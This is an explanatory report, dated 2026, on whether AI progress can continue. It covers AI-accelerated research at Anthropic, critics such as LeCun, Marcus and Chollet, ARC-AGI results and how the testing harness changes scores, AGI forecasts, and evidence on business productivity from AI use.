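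Some critics doubt that the November delay amounts to much. A software blogger objects in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. Anthropic's October prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The blogger accepts that there probably was a delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The more serious problem is that a lab that waits alone does not slow its rivals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Amodei, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

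In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asks Congress for speed limits. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, and he wants the law to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October, or roughly one every month or two. At that rate, a lab waiting 60 to 90 days would usually be doing its research with a model at least one behind its best.

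A law of that kind would slow AI progress, though it looks unlikely soon. President Trump rejected the September proposal, and China's leader called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI now does some of the work of building AI, which hardly happened when the boom began, and this works against the factors that could slow progress. Anthropic sorted the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did. In March 2026 Claude led 1 percent of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from a broad request and a person approved the result. By August it led 26 percent, though no part was fully automated. The ratings were Claude's own, and they exactly matched staff ratings 59 percent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed 35 percent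 of the time.

Claude also wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, has questioned how much this speeds up research. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results, they would work only twice as fast even if the coding took no time. Claude is also weakest at deciding what to try. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was far behind them at choosing goals.

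The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. They reported on 5 November that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from 15 before, or 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, they estimated that the company's overall progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, mostly to AI helping researchers rather than working alone.

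The speed-up is uncertain. When METR added other labs' models to the comparison, it fell to 1.4. Much of the evidence also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change of pace. METR also warned that its index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

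Anthropic's own published estimates of the speed-up had been below a doubling, at least 1.5 times with Opus 5.5 in September and 1.7 with Haiku 5.5. METR says its own figure is higher mainly because it counted newer, unreleased models. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed. METR (2026) also judged that the company's February report on this risk did not support its reassuring conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR told the Associated Press that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

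Whether the speed-up will grow depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, which produces better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this loop with elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop shows whether it can sustain itself. If the product is 0.5, a 1 percent improvement brings a further 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on, until the gains die out at a total of 2 percent. If the product is 1.1, each gain is bigger than the last. In September, Cunningham and his co-authors concluded from a rough calculation that such loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but seemed to be getting stronger.

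That is compatible with METR's finding, because a loop with a product of 0.5 dies out but still doubles every gain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds, in a similar model, that a lab can cross into self-amplifying progress before anyone sees it speed up, and can also progress very fast without crossing. Labs that learn from one another's improvements can amplify their progress together even if none of them could do so alone. So the pace at one company is not enough to tell whether the industry's progress is self-amplifying.

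Six forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who study how soon AI could automate AI research, revised their forecasts on 10 November to take in METR's result. By Globaia's account, all six now expect an AI in 2027 that can match the best human researchers at choosing what to work on and do all their coding, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. If the speed-up was a one-time jump, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it feeds on itself, their model projects four to five years' worth. METR's data fit either case, so the forecasters have had to guess, and they consider their analysis highly preliminary.

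## Could today's methods stop short of general intelligence?

The forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 assume that today's methods are enough. Several well-known researchers doubt this. They agree that language models keep improving, but think the models lack something that more compute can't supply. They disagree about what is missing, and some of their proposed remedies conflict.

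### Four arguments for a dead end

Yann LeCun has both expertise and a financial interest in the argument. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative to language models, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

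LeCun finds the gap clearest in the physical world. In Seoul in October, he pointed out that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, though any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, as IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reported. In a later interview, which IT之家 covered on 30 November, he compared a large model's training data with what a young child sees. The model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are word-sized pieces of text. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of about 115 terabytes. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

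The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than he suggests. Most of what the eye sends is repetition, since one second of a room looks much like the next, and people who are blind from birth develop full human intelligence without sight. Labs also train models on images and on problems with checkable answers, so the limits of training on text alone would not necessarily apply to those models.

LeCun's stronger objection is that a language model can describe the consequences of an action without working them out. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI* gives his example: asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to get there too. He wants to build "world models", which predict in abstract terms what will happen after each possible action, so that a system can search for a sequence of actions that reaches its goal. The evidence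 for this approach is still small in scale. In a March 2026 paper, a world model with only 15 million adjustable numbers succeeded 96 percent of the time on simple control tasks.

He also predicts that by early 2027 everyone will find it obvious that AI needs a new approach, though nobody may have one by then. That is only weeks away, and the labs' spending plans show no sign of this change in opinion.

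Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argues that reliable AI needs both neural networks and conventional software, and he predicts that scaling networks alone won't produce it. Neural networks calculate what is plausible, so they sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. Conventional programs follow rules exactly but fail in cases nobody foresaw. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), Marcus claimed in a November interview that the labs have been adding conventional software since late 2023 but won't admit it.

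Some recent evidence supports his worry about reliability. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI at work inside those companies. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, which would explain much of the gap. But his figures still show progress on messy work, though slower, and a dead end would require progress to stop.

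Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that a model trained on text learns what a person would say next, but not whether saying or doing that would work. In his view, intelligence means pursuing goals and learning from the results, and a system should keep learning for as long as it runs. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

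Labs have already moved part of the way towards Sutton's position, because reinforcement learning trains models on results. But a released model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually stay fixed. A new employee becomes much more useful over six months in a job, and Sutton's objection will hold until AI systems improve in the same way without retraining. Sutton also disagrees with Marcus about the remedy. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he observed that methods that exploit more compute had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge.

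François Chollet, a former Google engineer, wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because enough practice or memorised examples can produce that skill. He measures intelligence by how efficiently someone learns a new skill. Chollet thought that language models mostly reapplied patterns from their training, so they should fail on problems unlike any they had seen. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years (reprinted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). His argument has been the easiest of the four critics' to check, because he turned it into a test.

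### ARC-AGI, a test of novelty

Each task in the first two versions of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns every input into its output, and the rule changes from task to task. The player has to work it out and apply it to a new grid. In this simplified example, each digit is a colour and 0 is an empty cell:

```
Example 1         Example 2         Test
2 0 0   0 0 0     4 0 0   0 0 0     0 6 0
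0 0 3 → 0 0 0     0 0 0 → 4 0 0     0 0 7 → ?
0 0 0   2 0 3     5 0 0   5 0 0     0 8 0
```

The first example could mean that coloured cells fall until something stops them, or that they all move to the bottom row. In the second example the 4 stops on top of the 5, so the cells must be falling. So in the test, the 7 drops to the bottom and the 6 lands on the 8. Most people see this in seconds, and memorising answers to other tasks would not help.

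ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

| Version | Launched | Early score by language models | Later score | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0 percent | 75.7 percent (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) | Five years |
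| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Low single digits | 84.6 percent (Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1 percent | 62.7 percent (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Under six months |

Chollet was right about the models of 2020 to 2024, which barely improved on his test as they got bigger. Reasoning models did much better because they could propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another before answering. Their method had changed as well as their scale, so the result supports his criticism of pure scaling but undermines the idea that a solution could not be based on language models.

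A high score on the grids does not prove general ability, though. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million adjustable numbers, trained only on ARC data for about four hours on one chip. It solved about 76 percent of version 1's public tasks but only 17 percent of version 2's. It did well on version 1 because its designers tailored it to the problem, and it can do nothing else. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger got 13.33 percent on version 2's public tasks without a neural network. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), has called for better ways to measure machine cognition for similar reasons.

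### Why one model got two scores

Astra scored 62.7 percent or 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* from ARC Prize, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the test. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories into a summary.

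OpenAI had complained about the difference in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's official harness at the time discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this finding, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support it.

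Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness even with its extra reasoning switched off, 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that a misleading comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent used scores from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent. That is still an eightfold improvement, so the difference in harness explains only part of the jump.

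Either harness could reasonably be called the fair one. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to human conditions, because people who play the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning it preserves, and every company would tune its own memory system. The Standard harness is therefore better for comparing companies' models, while the 99.9 percent is more relevant to whether a system built on a language model can master an unfamiliar game.

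Both figures depend on how many games the model won and how many actions it needed compared with a human baseline. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score about 48 percent on the public games, although people can solve all of them.

Astra's efficiency is the hardest result for Chollet's side to explain away. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and in the Provider Adapter harness Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could win, and it has acknowledged that this was wrong. It calls Astra a "step-function change" but does not call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the world mostly doesn't. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently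 as a person can, a standard Astra has met for one family of games.

ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where nobody sets the goal. Mathematics already offers some evidence. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the field's most famous open problem. Their proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If mathematicians confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, it will be very hard to argue that language models only recombine what they have read. However, Alpöge worked on the proof too, and LeCun has always made an exception for mathematics and code, where a system can check its own work.

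### Do tools prove the critics right?

Marcus has recommended "neurosymbolic" AI, a neural network surrounded by hand-written rules, for more than twenty years, and he counts a model inside a harness as this kind of AI. He got an example in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Infobae cites an estimate by researchers in Abu Dhabi and London that 98.4 percent of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

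The rules' share of the code is a poor guide to how much of the work they do. Most of Claude Code's rules handle permissions, tools and memory, and contain no expertise in the user's task. The model supplies that expertise, whereas XCON, the 1980s expert system, held its specialists' knowledge in its rules. The rules still matter, though. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, found that until 2025 a model left to itself for ten steps would lose track of its task.

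A harness might give a model better memory or programs to run, and ARC-AGI-3 results help to separate the two. With the Provider Adapter harness, which gave it better memory but no programs to run, Astra still solved nearly everything. It also invented its own algebraic shorthand for the rules of each game, so a neural network had developed symbols without a programmer supplying them. A different test supports Marcus. According to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent on the Standard harness and 99.95 percent with ordinary programming tools. This is the company's own figure, apparently for the 25 public games, which developers can study in advance. But Opus 5 wrote the 734 scripts it used, so the rules for solving the games still came from the network.

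Marcus was therefore right that conventional software makes neural networks more dependable, and the labs were slow to say so. He was wrong if he meant that networks could never learn to produce and use symbols themselves. Who deserves the credit matters little to the boom, because the companies that make the models also sell the harnesses. LeCun rejects the fix because he regards tools as outside additions that don't change how a model learns. His best evidence comes from robotics, where a 2025 study of seven models that control robots found that a change of lighting or camera angle could sharply reduce their success.

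### What the surveys asked

Expert opinion supported the critics in early 2025. For a report that March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading AI society, asked 475 people, mostly academics, whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76 percent thought this unlikely or very unlikely. The question was ambiguous, because respondents could have counted reasoning models and harnesses either as current approaches or as the new ideas the field needed. The survey also came before any model did well on the second and third versions of ARC-AGI.

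Other surveys ask for dates, and each one describes a different machine.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over a team of the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes a long Turing test, does well in exams and coding, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 (median) |
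| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median, if it arrives before 2100) |

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but their median estimate for every occupation was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording and had no firm view of the timing.

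The median forecast for general AI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, has hardly moved. It was 2033 in February 2026, according to jdinkla's list. This may be because the question requires a robot to assemble a model car kit. A system that could do all office work would not count without that ability, so news about reasoning models matters less to this question than to the others.

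The widest gap between forecasts cannot be explained by whether AGI must include physical work, because the Forecasting Research Institute leaves physical work out and still gets one of the latest dates. Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, so the chance by 2050 is about 40 percent. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which put a 35 to 65 percent chance on AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. The two definitions are close, so the two groups disagree about the pace of progress. The AI Futures forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development, and they wrote after METR's report on Anthropic. The panel answered in April and May, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was still under 1 percent.

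thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, takes a position between them. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless people deliberately slow down. He thinks some forecasters are overreacting to METR after reacting too little to earlier evidence.

The AI Futures Project's record of forecasts gives reason for caution. When its members published their AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, the lead author's median for an "intelligence explosion" was 2028, and others on the team had later dates, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That December, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved its forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. By April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved the lead author's date for that automation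 from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing each change, but dates that move this far in a year depend heavily on the latest few observations.

### The record of past predictions

Both sides have a long list of misses.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965): machines will be able to do any work a person can within 20 years | Wrong by decades |
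| Elon Musk, 2019: a million self-driving Tesla taxis on the road in 2020 | Wrong, though Waymo later ran driverless taxis in several American cities |
| Marcus, March 2022: "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" | Wrong about the pace of progress, partly right about adding conventional software |
| Press reports, November 2024: larger models are bringing smaller gains | Plausible for training on more text, wrong about progress overall |
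| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months | Late: Claude wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 |
| Commentators, August 2025: GPT-5 shows a plateau | Wrong: Epoch AI's index kept rising at about the same rate |

Marcus's article came out eight months before ChatGPT. Its claim that neural networks would keep making things up has held up far better than its title. The claims of a plateau in 2024 and 2025 relied too heavily on one disappointing model, or one slowing method, as evidence about the whole field. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, made a similar mistake early in 2026 when he concluded that AI was in a slump. According to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, Wiblin publicly withdrew the claim after looking again at the coding agents that had appeared in December.

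Optimists have usually underestimated how long the last part of a job would take. Self-driving cars could handle most of a journey years before anyone could remove the driver, because rare situations were the hardest, and Waymo's taxis still work only in certain areas. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon do all white-collar work because it has succeeded at coding. Simon's error is less instructive, since he was extrapolating from programs that could barely do anything outside a laboratory.

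The sceptics' record over the past four years is worse, and that should count against anyone who predicts a stall within months. It matters less for whether today's methods are a dead end, because LeCun could be right that language models will never run a household robot even if Marcus is wrong about every date.

### Useful without being general

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, describe what failing to reach AGI might look like if the systems stay useful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which brought sweeping changes over decades. American factories took about forty years to get large gains from electric power, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread as fast as people and organisations can change, and they do not think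 that crossing an AGI threshold would suddenly transform the economy.

On this view, a dead end would cause most users little disruption. They would keep the models they had, and developers would go on improving the software around them. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that this software has a lot of room to improve. Changes to memory alone nearly tripled one model's score without retraining.

Investors would do worse, because a company that bought chips in 2026 could fail long before customers had reorganised their work to use them fully. AI could still become as valuable as electricity, but the gains would come late and go largely to the businesses that use it.

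Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest when applied to AI companies. A lab can use a new model in its own research within days, with no outside customers to persuade and few old habits to change. If AI can do that research well enough to fix its remaining weaknesses, slow adoption elsewhere would not hold back its progress.

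## Do the people and firms that use AI gain enough to keep paying?

However quickly AI labs adopt their own models, they need outside customers to pay for the next ones. Companies that buy AI to find out what it can do may stop when their budgets for experiments run out, while those that save more than they spend will probably carry on, even in a recession, because stopping would cost them money. Cloud companies' capital spending makes sense only if the businesses that buy their services eventually become more productive, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*.

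### The claim that 95 percent got nothing

The MIT study that fed doubts about AI in autumn 2025 is the best-known evidence that customers gain little, and also the weakest. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote that 95 percent of organisations were "getting zero return" from generative AI. They worked on Project NANDA, which began at the MIT Media Lab and develops ways for AI agents to work together. They reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

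The 95 percent seems to come from a single chart, which shows how far organisations got with two kinds of AI.

| Share of organisations that | General chatbots | Tools for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80 percent | 60 percent |
| Ran a pilot | 50 percent | 20 percent |
| Succeeded | 40 percent | 5 percent |

The 95 percent is everyone outside the bottom right-hand corner, including the 80 percent who never ran a pilot of a task-specific tool. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, points out that a quarter of those who did run a pilot succeeded. Among those who piloted general chatbots, four in five succeeded.

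A tool also counted as a success only if users or executives described a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so one that saved a little money counted as a failure. The NANDA researchers cautioned that their figures came from interviews, not company accounts. Raynovich (2025) writes in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* that Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, read the report several times and could not work out where the 95 percent came from. Raynovich counters with a database of more than 130 companies that reported gains, but he collected success stories, so it can't show how often AI fails.

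Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) describes traders reacting to the headline and selling as if the report's findings applied to AI as a whole.

A more useful finding is that only 40 percent of the companies had bought an official subscription, while workers at more than 90 percent of them regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she still drafted in ChatGPT because its answers were better. This favours the labs over companies that sell specialised tools built on the labs' models. The lawyer would not trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts, though, because it forgot what each client wanted.

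### Are programmers faster with AI?

Programmers adopted AI early, and their work leaves detailed records, so most careful studies are about them. In controlled experiments on isolated tasks, programmers with AI finished 21 to 56 percent faster. METR ran a more realistic trial in early 2025. Experienced developers listed tasks they already planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

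METR (2026) then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. From August 2025 it recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers were 18 percent faster with AI and the new ones 4 percent faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason.

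Suppose a developer has ten tasks. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts each of the other two from 20 hours to two. She is unwilling to do those two by hand, so she submits only the eight to the trial. The trial finds that AI saves no time, even though it saves her 36 hours.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. The refusals are also some evidence that developers would pay for AI, since they were turning down $50 an hour to avoid working without it. But METR had cut the rate from $150, and it warns that developers' own estimates of their speed can be quite wrong. People may pay for a tool simply because they enjoy using it.

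*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company over more than two years. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for checking before they go into the product. Using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

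The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase reflects changes across the whole company, and the main estimate in He et al. is that AI raised pull requests by 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave average effects of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

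The company set no limit on AI spending and encouraged its engineers to experiment, so the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The gain was 44 percent in code projects started since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Many large companies depend on code written long before 2022.

Spending on the company's main AI tool grew faster than developers' output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, it rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or from roughly $1.60 to $19 per pull request.

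Suppose a developer costs the company $15,000 a month in pay and overheads. The $856 AI bill is about 6 percent of that, so if AI raises output by 46 percent, the company comes out ahead as long as an eighth of the extra work is useful. But labs need their customers' bills to keep growing. If this bill rose another tenfold, to about $8,600, it would be 57 percent of the developer's cost, and a 46 percent gain would no longer cover it.

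Nobody measured what the extra work was worth. He and colleagues ruled out the obvious ways of gaming the target, since pull requests got bigger and the added ones were more often new features or bug fixes than routine upkeep. But each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not undo changes more often, which is some reassurance about quality.

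### Where the gains go

Customers benefit from code only once the product is finished. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and measured the effect at each stage of making software. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and interactive agents write and edit it on request. The last column also includes autonomous agents, which finish a task unsupervised.

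| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | about +290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

AI tends to write wordy code, so the first row is inflated. Releases, the finished versions that users can install, are the best measure here of what customers receive. Autonomous agents could not publish releases themselves, and the researchers counted their contribution to releases as zero.

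Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to "weak links", the human steps that limit everything after them. They model each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort, neither of which can easily replace the other. With their estimates, and human effort held constant, the standard formula for such a combination is:

**Output of a stage = (0.75 × P^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)**

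P is the output of the previous stage, scaled so that its level before AI is 1. Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times their old level.

1. Putting 3.28 into the formula gives 1.54 for files.
2. Putting 1.54 back in gives 1.30 for commits.
3. Three more rounds give 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for projects and 1.09 for releases.

The measured figure for releases was 1.10. The close match is weak evidence for the model, which the researchers call highly stylised, because they chose its two parameters to fit these same measurements. In the model, if AI wrote unlimited code and did nothing else, releases would rise by 9.5 percent instead of 9.1. Tools that only write code could therefore add almost nothing more, and further gains would have to come from speeding up the later stages. Interactive agents have begun to do that, which is probably why they raised releases by 20 percent.

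*Data from: Who is using AI to code?*, published in January 2026, tracked 160,000 developers. Its abstract gives a far smaller estimate, a 3.6 percent rise in code contributions, even though AI was writing about 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States. Coding agents have spread further since then.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps added to Apple's App Store each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But each month's new apps together got no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Downloads of new apps in Google's store were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued a decline that began before coding agents arrived.

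The new apps may be poor, or people may have no more time for apps than before. Either way, someone who pays for AI to build an app that nobody downloads is likely to cancel. This doesn't apply to firms that write software for their own use, and that software doesn't appear in app stores.

### Why company profits have barely moved

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. In the survey, 80 percent of those who used AI at work said it made them more productive. Only 37 percent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, and 6 percent credited it with both "significant" value and at least 5 percent of that profit. The 37 and 6 percent figures had not changed in a year, though the share of organisations using AI on a large scale had risen from 38 to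 44 percent.

These are opinions, and even an executive who sees the accounts can only guess how much of the profit is due to AI. But the gap could exist even if everyone is right. Suppose a firm pays 1,000 people $100,000 each, and AI saves each of them two hours in a 40-hour week. That time is worth $5 million a year. But if the firm employs the same number of people and sells no more than before, its profit falls by whatever it spent on AI. The staff might use the time to leave earlier, or to do more careful work that no customer pays extra for.

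Cutting jobs is the most direct way to turn saved time into profit, but firms have done it less often than expected. In 2025, 32 percent of survey respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and in 2026, 14 percent said it had.

Savings on software are easier to see. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build its own with AI. A firm that saves a licence fee has a good reason to keep paying for AI, but it also has to maintain the software it builds, and the burden of maintenance made expert systems fail.

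About 20 percent of respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, while 60 percent expected it to invest more over the next year. Michael Chui of McKinsey says companies increasingly treat chatbots like office software, as a necessary cost of doing business. That kind of spending is hard to cut, but it is small. Coding agents cost far more, and cost can limit their use even at firms that benefit from AI. The firms that gain most from AI were about three times as likely as others to say it had.

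### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. On 17 November 2025, it changed the question from use "in producing goods or services" to use in "any business function". An accounting firm that used a chatbot only to draft emails could reasonably have answered no to the old question but should answer yes to the new one. Reported use nearly doubled, to 18 percent, according to *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* by Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to businesses. Poleg, who charts the survey, therefore warns against reading the jump as growth.

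On the new question, the share of firms using AI moved between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 37 percent. TechInformed puts the figure for all firms in the second quarter at just over 21 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on extra questions in the same survey, finds that 57 percent of adopters use AI in no more than three functions.

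McKinsey's figure is nearly nine in ten, but its respondents came disproportionately from big companies, with more than a third working for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The Census counts all firms equally, regardless of size. When researchers weight its answers by number of employees, the Census figure rises from 18 percent to 32 percent.

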